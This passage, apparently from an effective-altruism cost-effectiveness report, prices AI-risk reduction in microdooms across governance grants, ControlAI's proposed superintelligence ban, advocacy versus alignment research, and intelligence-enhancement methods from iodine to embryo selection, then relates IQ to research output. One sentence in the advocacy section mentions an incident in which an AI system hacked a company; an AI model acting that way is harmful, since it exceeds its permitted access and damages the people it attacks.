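- Having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- Higher offices he might later hold would double his effect.

The product is 1 in 5,000, or 200 microdooms. A donation of $85,000 therefore averts two microdooms, at $42,500 each. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) redid the election part of the estimate with ranges instead of single numbers, and got a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point. Neyman's figure of 200 microdooms converts this to $18,000 to $190,000 per microdoom. The result depended most on the cost of a vote. Dickens did not estimate how much a seat in Congress lowers risk, leaving that for later.

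Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, trailing 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Neyman had given Bores only a 20% chance, so the defeat alone is weak evidence about the estimate. The spending is more informative. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that safety-minded super PACs, political funds with no spending limit, put $19 million into supporting Bores, and an industry-backed one spent $8 million against him. At $300 a vote, $19 million would buy about 63,000 votes in a district where about 90,000 people usually vote in the primary, so later money must have bought votes at a far higher price.

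W also depends on the winner. Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores. If he delivers half of what Bores would have, Neyman's cost estimate doubles to $85,000 per microdoom. If he delivers nine-tenths, it rises to $425,000.

Larger grants could fund ControlAI's campaign for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give their organisation about a 10% chance of securing a ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They don't estimate how much risk a ban would avert. If the campaign takes three years and a ban cuts risk by Greenblatt's 26 percentage points, $150 million averts an expected 26,000 microdooms, at about $5,800 each.

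The probabilities in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* come mostly from gut feeling, according to its footnote. In the discussion under the proposal, one critic asked why the larger budget should give a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%. An author answered that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. The footnote also lists six barriers the campaign must clear, one of which is making AI a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. For a 10% chance of a ban, the probability of clearing each barrier must average 68%. At 40% each, the chance of a ban is 0.4%, and a microdoom costs about $140,000. That is still a tenth of the alignment benchmark, because R is so large.

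ControlAI's record with lawmakers is better documented. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counts 125 UK parliamentarians who signed its statement within 16 months, after outreach by about three staff. That is fast compared with eight other British campaigns, though the comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI. The signatures have led to debates and a proposed amendment, but no law so far. Nobody has estimated how much 125 signatures raise P.

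| What the money buys | Source of the inputs | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| A chance of a superintelligence ban | Miotti and colleagues, with Greenblatt's R | $5,800 |
| The same, with 40% for each barrier | Illustrative | $140,000 |
| A first-day donation to Bores | Neyman | $42,500 |
| New careers in AI governance | Neyman | $42,500 to $425,000 |
| Better institutions | The landscape analysis | $100,000, or $10 million on the commenter's reading |
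| A national testing law | Illustrative | $2.5 million |

The row on careers is based on a comparison in Neyman's post. The $8.5 million that would notionally elect Bores could instead create about ten governance careers. Neyman thought these were worth less than Bores's election, though perhaps not ten times less.

Many funders can't buy the cheapest items. American charities that take tax-deductible donations can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates, and an individual could give Bores at most $7,000. A foundation's marginal governance grant usually pays for research, training or briefings, so the career row is a better guide to such a grant than the election row.

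### Advocacy compared with technical research

Dickens makes the fullest case for advocacy in a 2025 landscape report for Rethink Priorities. Companies and philanthropists already pay for technical safety research, while most of what companies spend on policy goes towards opposing regulation. Even within governance, researchers outnumber advocates by about three to one. Research is also slow to produce benefits, and transformative AI may be close. In its summary of the report, Rethink Priorities puts funding for getting safety measures adopted at under 10% of funding for research, though Dickens did not seriously try to measure the gap between research and policy.

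Under the logarithmic model used for alignment researchers, a field a tenth the size would avert microdooms at a tenth of the price. That assumes doubling advocacy would remove as much risk as doubling research, which is the point in dispute. Dickens thinks policy is more tractable, because alignment is nowhere near solved, whereas SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. In an earlier model with made-up inputs, Dickens found donations to policy about three times as cost-effective as donations to technical research. The ratio rose above 1,000 with more pessimistic inputs and fell below one if alignment had a nearly even chance of being solved without government help.

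According to another argument from 2026, much technical work changes little even when it succeeds. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. They will spend on safety until another dollar earns more elsewhere. If a charity pays for work the company would have done, the company can spend less on it and put the savings into building more capable AI.

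Public concern may adjust in the same way. Visible failures frighten companies and governments into working harder on safety, failures become rarer, and concern fades. Proponents of this argument cite the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked a company, and say that companies' incentives to invest in safety rose sharply afterwards. So grants that prevent small public failures could delay the reaction that would prevent a large one.

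In the chain's terms, the claim is that W is high for technical research too. If companies would have done half the work anyway, the alignment price doubles to $3 million per microdoom, and at 90% it reaches $15 million. The argument includes no measurement of how far companies cut back, and it doesn't apply to work with little commercial use, such as ambitious alignment research or ways to verify a treaty. Its author also concedes that companies can respond to advocacy by lobbying harder. The argument is therefore more useful for choosing which research to fund than for deciding whether to fund research at all.

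R depends on technical research, which is a good argument for funding it. A law can require only what somebody knows how to do. Even Greenblatt's strong agreement leaves a 19% risk, down from 45%, and part of that drop comes from giving safety researchers time to finish and apply their work. An agreement that added ten years would be worth much less if nobody used the time for safety research. Research can also help without legislation, because a company can adopt a published method immediately. Governance advocates answer that companies already leave many known precautions unused, and on present evidence that seems right for the simpler precautions. Their argument doesn't apply to controlling systems much more capable than people, which is still an unsolved problem.

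### Failure and backfire

A policy campaign can leave the world worse off, whereas a failed research project usually just wastes its money. One critic of ControlAI's plan argues that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that convincing governments of AI's power could start an arms race. Miotti and colleagues reply in the discussion that entrepreneurs start companies with or without such warnings, and that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution.

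Even a modest chance of such a race could cancel out the three-year campaign's expected benefit. Suppose the campaign has a 0.4% chance of winning a ban and a 10% chance of speeding up a race enough to add one percentage point of risk. The expected benefit and harm are then both about 1,000 microdooms.

Other failures are less dramatic:

- **Opposition.** Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that the industry's super PAC might not exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted state AI laws. Dickens thought Neyman's 10% discount for this sort of reaction too low.
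- **Uneven rules.** A national law may slow careful developers while reckless ones elsewhere catch up.
- **Weak laws.** A poor law might use up the will to pass a better one. Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, with examples both ways.
- **The wrong message.** *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. Among 3,467 British adults, human extinction was the AI harm that least moved readers to act. ControlAI's public campaign is about extinction alone, though its success in private briefings suggests that lawmakers may respond differently.

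The effects of even a failed bill can be hard to judge. People who favour regulation still disagree about whether SB 1047 did net harm. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* leans towards the view that the bill helped, because the ideas in its provisions survived and shaped the RAISE Act.

### What the attention of 2026 changes

AI is getting more political attention in the US. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In one large survey, AI had grown in importance to American voters more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th of 39.

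Attention raises P when it brings a measure close to an even chance. A campaign that raises the odds of passage by a given small proportion adds about five times as much probability to a bill with a 50% chance as to one with a 5% chance. Above 50%, the gain shrinks again, and W grows because the bill would probably pass anyway. Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on AI regulation regardless of what the super PACs did.

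Attention also brings money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that by June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, with the safety side slightly ahead, and the main industry fund had raised over $100 million. The next dollar for a famous candidate probably buys much less than it did in October 2025. Briefing officials and drafting rules have drawn less money, and this work may be worth more now that officials have reason to listen.

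For the comparison with enhancement, $1 million per microdoom is a reasonable working price for governance grants, within a range of $100,000 to $10 million. The ends of the range match the two readings of the institutional estimate, and $1 million is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. These figures leave out the lowest prices, which depend on a campaign finance opportunity that has passed or on a gut estimate of winning a ban. They also assume that the grant does no harm. The difference between the $1 million for governance and the $1.5 million for alignment is far too small to show that governance is the better buy.

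## How much ability enhancement adds, for how many people and at what price

An ordinary grant averts a microdoom for roughly $1 million to $1.5 million. To compare an enhancement programme with such a grant, we need to know how many IQ points the method adds, how many people gain them and how much it costs per person. IQ is an imperfect proxy for the ability to solve hard problems, but studies of genes, lead and iodine all use it.

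### How to calculate the gain from embryo selection

A couple's embryos differ because each one inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest polygenic score instead of one picked at random, the expected gain in IQ points is

gain = k × 10.6 × r

k is how far the best embryo stands above the average of the embryos, in SDs. It depends only on the number of embryos and grows slowly, from 0.56 for two to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 10.6 is the spread among siblings. About half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, so the score's SD among siblings is 0.71 (the square root of one half) of its SD in the population, and 0.71 × 15 points is 10.6. The spread is a little smaller when parents resemble each other in ability.

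The last factor, r, is the accuracy of the score, measured as how many SDs siblings differ in ability, on average, for each SD they differ in score. Comparing strangers gives a higher number, because the score also reflects advantages that are correlated with genes, such as growing up in a richer family. Parents can't select for those advantages, because all their embryos would grow up in the same family.

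For a couple with five embryos and a score with an r of 0.45, the formula gives 1.16 × 10.6 × 0.45, or 5.5 points. But the top-scoring embryo may fail to implant, or the pregnancy may miscarry. If each transfer has an even chance of ending in a live birth and the clinic transfers the embryos in order of score, about half of the children born come from the top embryo, a quarter from the second, and so on. The average k of the children born falls from 1.16 to 0.66, and the gain falls to 3.1 points. With ten embryos, the gain falls from 7.3 to 5.3 points.

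### The estimates of 2014 and 2016

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, gave the figures that later writers started from. They assumed that common genetic variants explain half of the variation in adult intelligence and that a score captures all of that half, so r is 0.71. The last column below applies the formula with today's r of about 0.45, before losses.

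| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's average gain | Gain with an r of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.5 |

The gains in Shulman and Bostrom's column are upper limits. *SRG 4*, the notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists genetic studies that could predict 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence. A score that explains 2% has a correlation of 0.14 with intelligence, so selecting from ten embryos would add 2.3 IQ points rather than 11.5. Shulman and Bostrom expected significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They thought eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the effects much larger.

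Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, added costs and losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using figures from 2016 and 2017. Branwen pooled a dozen estimates of how much of the variation in intelligence common genetic variants explain and got 33% instead of 50%, which lowered the maximum gain from selecting among ten embryos to 9 IQ points. The best genetic predictor available in 2016 would have given about 3 points. Branwen then used records from two groups of IVF patients to model losses between egg collection and birth, including abnormal embryos, damage from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. After these losses, the estimated gain was 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

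Testing cost about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo, or $2,500 for five embryos, so each IQ point gained cost about $3,700 to $6,400. Branwen valued an IQ point at $3,270 to $16,151 of future earnings. The average couple lost $358 by selecting at the low value and gained $6,230 at the high value. These are private returns to a family and have no bearing on AI risk, but they show how much IVF losses can reduce a headline gain, in this case from 3 points to less than 1.

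### What newer scores add

The r of 0.45 comes from the most recent validation of a commercial score. Its developers built the score from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and kept siblings out of the training data so they could test the score on them. Among unrelated people, a score one SD higher went with a result 0.41 SDs higher on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Within 4,642 sibling pairs the figure was 0.36, so most of the association remained between siblings, which is the comparison that matters for embryos.

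They then corrected for the unreliability of the test, which has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at just 0.61, and that much noise makes the measured relationship weaker than the true one. After the correction, r is 0.46 in the British siblings, 0.41 in 736 pairs of American children, and 0.45 when the two are pooled. The correction is reasonable in principle, since a parent or funder cares about ability rather than the score on one short quiz. Without it, the couple with five embryos gains 2.5 points instead of 3.1.

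Outsiders can't fully check this result because the developers kept their method secret for commercial reasons. One of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the developers published the method. The editor accepted the paper but noted that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score explains. The developers also tested a score built from public data and report that it supports the same general conclusions about siblings.

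*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique, uses an estimate from a large study of siblings that common variants explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families. In a simulation of 100,000 families, the best possible score under that limit adds 6 points when parents choose among ten embryos, and an older score that explains 4.9% adds about 3.5. The new score's 7.3 points exceed the 6-point limit, apparently because they are corrected for noise in IQ tests and the 14% is not. Without that correction, the new score adds 5.8 points, just under the limit. The developers and the critic therefore nearly agree about the size of the effect, and most of the remaining gap comes from the correction.

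The critic also thinks an effect this small hardly matters, because the same person's IQ score typically moves by 8 points between two tests a month apart. That's a fair point for one pair of parents, but a funder paying for thousands of children can ignore it, because random variation averages out over that many children and leaves the true gain.

### What companies claim and charge

*How to Make Superbabies* estimates that embryo screening by the company Heliospect adds 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos, which fits the formula.

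Nucleus Genomics uses a larger number: its model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain from selection before any losses is about half that, or 7.15 points, because parents who don't select get an average embryo and not the worst one. That gain would imply an r of 0.44, which is in line with the best published validation.

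Companies' prices are harder to find than their claims. *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, a November 2026 broadcast about the scoring service of Herasight, another company, gives the price in its title. If $25,000 buys a score with an r of 0.45, a couple with five embryos pays about $8,000 per point after losses. A couple who could conceive naturally would also need IVF, which Branwen put at $10,000 or more even at the cheapest clinics, raising the price to about $11,000 per point. So a point costs more than it did in 2016, even though the scores are much better, because the price of the service has risen about tenfold.

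No one has measured the IQ gain in children selected as embryos using polygenic scores. The first was born in mid-2020 and is now about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls polygenic screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

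Research on disease scores gives some reason for that caution. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examines breast cancer scores in families and in real embryos. Choosing by genetic score instead of the usual visual grading of embryo quality typically moved the chosen embryo by only 10 to 12 points in the score ranking. Visual grading is meant to help the pregnancy succeed, so parents who override it may have more failed transfers, which would offset some of the gain. The formula doesn't include this loss.

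The gain also depends on ancestry. The developers of the new score trained it on people of European descent. In the American children, it kept 89% of its predictive strength among Hispanic participants, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asians, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children. A gain of 3.1 points would shrink to about 2.0 for an African American couple.

Selection for ability may also shift other traits. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts*, variants that raise IQ tend to go with a higher risk of autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and with lower conscientiousness (−0.25). Choosing the embryo with the best score for years of education could multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by 1.4. The new score looks better in this respect, because American children who score higher on it have fewer symptoms of ADHD and no more autistic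 traits. However, that result compares unrelated children, so family background could explain some of it. Choosing the best of ten embryos moves the score by only about 1.1 SDs, so side effects should be modest, but advocates of strong enhancement want to move it by ten SDs.

### Strong reprogenetics

Selecting from more embryos can't produce the 30 IQ points that count as strong enhancement here. If companies such as Ovelle make eggs plentiful, parents might choose among a hundred embryos and gain about 12 points. Branwen guesses that such a service would cost between $5,000 and $100,000. Choosing among a thousand embryos would raise the polygenic score by only 2.3 SDs and add about 15 points.

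TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates how much IQ would rise if repeated selection or editing raised a public polygenic score by 10 SDs. The score explains a little over 12% of the variance in IQ, which TsviBT rounds down to one ninth. A score's correlation with a trait is the square root of the share of variance it explains, so the correlation here is one third, and each SD of selection on the score should add a third of an SD of IQ. Ten SDs would then add 3.3 SDs, or 50 points.

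The 12% comes from comparing unrelated people. If 88% of the effect remains when siblings are compared, as it did for the newer score, the gain is 44 points. Using the newer score, with its r of 0.45, gives a gain of 67 points. So the 50-point figure does not exaggerate what the scores imply, provided the relationship stays linear at such extreme scores.

The predicted gains may not hold at extreme polygenic scores, because researchers fit these scores to people who nearly all lie within three SDs of the average, and nobody has ever had a score of plus ten. Variants that each add a little in ordinary genomes might add less, or become harmful, when thousands of them occur together. Even some people who favour enhancement would be surprised if a ten-SD gain in IQ in one generation came without serious side effects. Others reply that much of the variation in intelligence probably comes from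 rare harmful mutations, and that replacing these with the common version of the gene should be safe.

Supporters do have one case from another trait, height. Shawn Bradley, a former NBA player, is about seven SDs taller than average, and a study of his genome found an extreme number of ordinary height-raising variants, which suggests that their effects keep adding up. But Bradley is one man, and researchers picked him because he was so tall. They would not have noticed someone with as many of these variants who wasn't extremely tall.

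The 50 points are less than half of the seven SDs that TsviBT is aiming for. The children would still vary, because the score leaves most of the variation unexplained. If the bell curve held that far out, about 1 in 20,000 of them would reach seven SDs, so at $100,000 per child, producing one such person would cost $2 billion. To raise the average to seven SDs, a programme could start with exceptionally able parents, use a better score or select harder. With an r of 0.45, selection alone would have to reach about 16 SDs, which is even further from anything observed.

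The $100,000 is TsviBT's very rough estimate of the cost of producing one genome in a few months, or $2,000 per point. The estimate depends on someone first learning to induce meiosis, the division that makes eggs and sperm, in cells that a laboratory can keep growing. Branwen guesses $1 million to $100 million for iterated embryo selection, a closely related method, and neither guess is based on a working process.

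Both also leave out the main bottleneck, the cell's epigenetic state. Natural eggs and sperm acquire the right state as they mature. One possible shortcut is to take whole chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or embryos, which already carry the right marks, and combine the best ones. If nobody solves the epigenetic problem, the gain is zero however good the score is. The general equation should account for that doubt in U, the chance that the method works and people use it.

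Cloning would not require a score. Branwen estimates that cloning the most able available donor would add 3 to 4 SDs for perhaps $100,000, but many jurisdictions forbid it, and Branwen expects it to stay unused at any scale.

### Adults

The *Overview* gives adult gene editing an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 SDs (30 to 45 IQ points). Many brain cells would never receive the edits, and adults are past the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily.

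The number of edits needed is another obstacle. Branwen, writing about embryos, estimates that a typical variant adds about 0.2 IQ points. A polygenic score can use markers that are merely near the causal variant, but an editor has to change the causal variant itself, and Branwen thinks as few as 10% of the known markers may be causal. At that rate, five safe edits would add about 0.1 points. Adding 30 points would take about 1,500 edits in a large share of the brain's cells, even if each edit did as much in an adult as in an embryo. Researchers made about 2,600 edits in a single cell in 2019, but that record was for repeated edits, and Branwen doubts that it carries over to thousands of different sites.

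No credible price exists for this. Drugs and supplements would be cheap by comparison, but estimates of their effects are just as uncertain. *SRG 4* mentions that Branwen would not be surprised if creatine, a common supplement, added 3 IQ points in ordinary people.

### Raising a whole population's average

Lead and iodine programmes add a few points each for very large numbers of people at very low prices. The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker than their reputation suggests. One participant in *SRG 4* estimates that correcting iodine deficiency adds 3 to 4 points, but doesn't show the data. Another used American health surveys to calculate roughly that IQ may have risen by about 5 points as average lead levels in teenagers' blood fell from about 10 to 2 micrograms per decilitre between the late 1970s and early 1990s. Later reductions seem to have added little, so the benefit depends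 heavily on how polluted a place still is. Kolota's estimate that lead removal costs under $1 per point is no better supported.

In this illustrative estimate for iodine, every input is invented except the gain of 3.5 points per child who benefits. Suppose adding iodine to salt costs 10 cents a year for each person covered. In a population with 25 births a year per 1,000 people, that is $4 per birth. If a third of those births would otherwise have suffered from deficiency, the cost is $12 per child who benefits, or about $3.40 per point. Even at a hundred times that cost, iodine would be cheaper per point than buying an embryo score.

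A small gain for everyone does produce some of the exceptional people whose shortage was TsviBT's objection. In a population with a mean IQ of 100, about 1,350 people per million score above 145. If everyone gains 3.5 points, about 2,830 do. The table shows the cost of one additional person above each level, assuming that IQ follows a normal distribution and that the ablest children gain as much as the rest.

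| Level | Iodine, at $12 a child | Strong reprogenetics, at $100,000 a child |
|---|---|---|
| Above 145 | $8,000 | $160,000 |
| Above 160 | $240,000 | $420,000 |
| Above 175 | $18 million | $2.6 million |
| Above 205 (seven SDs) | over $2 trillion | $2 billion |

So the objection holds only at the far end of the IQ distribution. On these rough inputs, iodine produces people at the level of a very strong scientist more cheaply than reprogenetics would, and it needs no new science. Reprogenetics becomes cheaper somewhere above an IQ of 160. Embryo selection is poor value at every level, since at $25,000 per couple, one more person with an IQ above 145 costs over $20 million.

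Some of this overstates the case for iodine. Many of the children who benefit grow up where schools are poor and research jobs are rare, and the gain may go mainly to the children with the worst deficiency, not to the most able. A country can also correct the deficiency only once, as with lead.

### How many people would use it

*Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found 61% of people willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When asked in the abstract, people preferred screening for disease. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

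These choices were hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to pay or undergo injections, and people who would avoid a low score might not pay for a high one. People also seem to view choosing an embryo differently from changing its genes. In an older Pew Research poll, most Americans supported editing an embryo's genes to treat disease, but only 20% supported doing so to raise intelligence.

IVF use is the tighter limit, since only about 1% of American parents used it in 2016. The share has probably grown since, but Branwen doubts that selection could push it past about 10%, because the process is expensive and unpleasant. The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year. If 1% come from IVF and 61% of those parents select embryos, about 22,000 children a year gain an average of 3.1 IQ points. That raises the average of that year's births by 0.02 points and adds about twenty people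 above 145. If only a tenth of the willing parents pay the $25,000, selection adds about two people above 145.

A funder could subsidise the price, but many of the subsidised parents would have bought the service anyway, so the cost of each additional child is higher than the subsidy.

Law restricts the market further. Britain licenses embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, so its clinics can't offer selection for IQ. American federal law has no such rule, and companies sell the service there openly. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* describes Nucleus offering predictions of intelligence, height, eye colour and some 2,000 hereditary diseases. Most rich countries regulate editing and cloning much more strictly, and strong reprogenetics would probably fall under those rules or new ones.

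Nobody seems to have surveyed parents about a 50-point gain, and answers about a 3-point gain are a poor guide to how many would want it. A method that strong also needs far fewer users. At TsviBT's price, a thousand children a year would cost about $100 million, and around 240 of them would have IQs above 160, compared with roughly 110 of all children born in the US in a year. So for strong reprogenetics, uptake is a smaller worry than whether the method will work at all and whether the children will grow up in time to matter.

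### Prices side by side

In the table, "measured" means someone observed the figure, "modelled" means it was calculated from data, and "guessed" means it rests on someone's judgement or an invented input. The cost per person excludes research and development, which could cost more than everything else for the unproven methods.

| Method | Gain in IQ points | Cost per point | Cost per enhanced person |
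|---|---|---|---|
| Lead removal | 5, from a high starting level (modelled) | under $1 (guessed) | under $5 (guessed) |
| Iodine | 3 to 4 (guessed) | $3.40 (guessed) | $12 (guessed) |
| Embryo selection in 2016 | 0.39 to 0.68 (modelled) | $3,700 to $6,400 (modelled) | $2,500 (measured) |
| Embryo selection in 2026, for couples already using IVF | 3.1 (modelled) | $8,000 (modelled) | $25,000 (measured, but second-hand) |
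| The same, for couples who use IVF only to select | 3.1 (modelled) | $11,000 (modelled) | $35,000 (modelled) |
| Selection among 100 embryos from lab-grown eggs | 12 (modelled) | $400 to $8,000 (guessed) | $5,000 to $100,000 (guessed) |
| Strong reprogenetics | 50 (modelled) | $2,000 (guessed) | $100,000 (guessed) |
| Cloning | 45 to 60 (guessed) | about $2,000 (guessed) | $100,000 (guessed) |
| Adult gene editing | 30 to 45 at most (guessed) | no estimate | no estimate |

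## How higher ability turns into alignment research

A funder can use a price per IQ point only with an estimate of how much more alignment research people would do if their ability were higher. That depends on how many people a programme moves into the ability range where the hardest work gets done, and on how much more those people produce as a result.

### Small shifts and the far tail

On the usual scale, about 32 people in a million have an IQ above 160, which is 4 SDs above the mean. If everyone in a group gained 5 points, about 123 in a million would score above 160. The table shows how many times as many people in a group would be above each level after a gain, assuming a normal distribution.

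| Gain for the whole group | Above 115 | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 15 points | 3.2 | 7 | 17 | 43 |
| 50 points | 6.2 | 40 | 470 | 8,000 |

The multiples grow towards the right because a bell curve falls away faster, in proportion, the further it is from its centre. If a group gains d SDs, people exactly t SDs above the old mean become commoner by a factor of

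exp(t × d − d²/2)

Because t multiplies d in the exponent, the effect of a 5-point gain grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 with each additional SD above the mean. A gain too small to notice in a classroom can therefore quadruple the number of people at the extreme.

These multiples apply only to people who get the gain, and the baseline they multiply is tiny. Roughly 22,000 American children a year might gain 3.1 IQ points from embryo selection, which would put about one more of them above 160.

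The upper tail of IQ may not follow a normal curve. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) gives the IQ range of the top 1% as about 137 to over 200. A cutoff of 137 implies a standard deviation of 16, and a normal curve with that standard deviation predicts fewer than two living people above 200. Either very high scores are more common than the curve predicts, or the tests that produce them use a different scale, as older IQ tests for children did when they divided mental age by actual age.

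A fatter tail makes the multiples smaller. If the curve is normal up to an IQ of 145 and then falls by a constant proportion per point, gains of 5, 15 and 50 points multiply the number of people above 160 by about 3, 27 and 5,000. These multiples are still large, so the shape of the tail matters less than whether people above 160 produce more.

### Output among the most able

The best-known evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and planned to run for fifty years. His team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test for students four or five years older, because gifted children bunch together at the top of ordinary school tests and a harder test spreads them out. The first three cohorts came from the top 1% of ability (2,188 members), the top 0.5% (778) and the top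 0.01% (501). Two later cohorts brought the total above 5,000.

By age 33, about 25% of the first cohort, over 30% of the second and over 50% of the third had a doctorate, compared with an American base rate of about 1%. Since the cohorts grew up at different times, the researchers also compared the top and bottom quarters within the first two, and the top quarter did better on doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities. RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?* (2025), an article from a company that sells IQ tests, gives odds ratios of 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents and 4.55 to 4.97 for publications. It describes these as "times more likely", but odds ratios overstate the difference when an outcome is common. For example, 13.2% of the top quarter and 4.8% of the bottom quarter held patents, so the top quarter was 2.75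 times as likely to hold one.

In the top-0.01% cohort, 19% of those who qualified on mathematics held a patent by their mid-thirties. That is four times the share in the bottom quarter of the top 1%, a group with IQs very roughly 20 points lower.

These results count against the threshold hypothesis, the idea that ability stops mattering beyond an IQ of about 120. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) reviews the wider literature and finds little consistent support for the hypothesis. Several of the studies that found a threshold were small, and their estimates of where it lies differed.

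Mathematics competitions provide evidence from further up the ability distribution. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point, out of a maximum of 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations over their careers. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists with a mathematics PhD were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the ten best departments.

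That last ratio rests on very few people, since 0.2% of 4,710 is about nine medallists. It also compares ranks, and the number of Fields Medals doesn't rise when mathematicians get better, so ten times as many gold medallists would not mean ten times as many Fields medallists. The same is largely true of tenure at the top fifty universities. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) looked at 126 science awards and found that one in 56 mathematics Olympiad gold medallists had won one, compared with one in 862 Caltech graduates. But it found no winners from the biology Olympiad and only one from chemistry, so the link may be peculiar to mathematics, where careers peak early. The citation figure is less striking, but it's a better guide to how much more work gets done.

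### How far ability causes the output

Children who score well get more help. According to a reader's comment under Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the writer Erik Hoel objects that 95% of one gifted sample had some form of academic acceleration, so the research did not show the effect of talent alone. Wai and Brown describe SMPY data that support part of this objection. Students who had more science and mathematics opportunities before university went on to earn more doctorates and produce more publications and patents, even after researchers partly adjusted for ability. Enhanced children would probably get extra teaching too, so a forecast can include its effect if there are enough good teachers and places.

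The strongest causal evidence comes from Finland. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked army IQ tests, taken by conscripts at about age 20, to tax records and European patents for about 350,000 men, of whom 4,754 became inventors. Agarwal and colleagues report that being in the top tenth for IQ adds 2 to 3 percentage points to an average chance of becoming an inventor of about 1%. The effect gets steeper towards the top. It also holds when comparing brothers close in age, which removes the influence of whatever they share, such as their parents' wealth and education. Selecting among a couple's embryos creates the same kind of difference between siblings, so comparing brothers is the right comparison for enhancement.

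But the top tenth begins at an IQ of only 119, and the study groups IQ into tenths, so its results cannot distinguish 125 from 165. Patents are also a loose proxy for research on an unsolved theoretical problem. Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes the study's finding that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation the model captures, but the model does not explain most of what determines who invents.

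Even among people of exceptional ability, research output depends on circumstances. Agarwal and Gaule report that Olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. An iodine programme would create most of its able people in low-income countries, so it would buy less research than its low cost per person above IQ 145 suggests.

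### A weak correlation and a skewed output

In a meta-analysis that Wai and Brown cite, measured intelligence and creative achievement correlate at only 0.16 across the general population, or 0.21 after correction for unreliable tests. For scientific achievement, the uncorrected correlation is 0.19. A correlation of 0.2 means that intelligence accounts for about 4% of the variation in achievement. Most of these studies relied on self-reported achievements, and they excluded gifted samples.

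A weak correlation between IQ and achievement can still produce large differences at the top. If achievement follows a bell curve, the correlation is 0.2 and all of it is causal, a group with 50 extra IQ points (3.3 SDs) would average 0.67 SDs higher in achievement and have nearly eight times the usual number of people in the top one in a thousand. With 15 extra points, it would have about twice the usual number.

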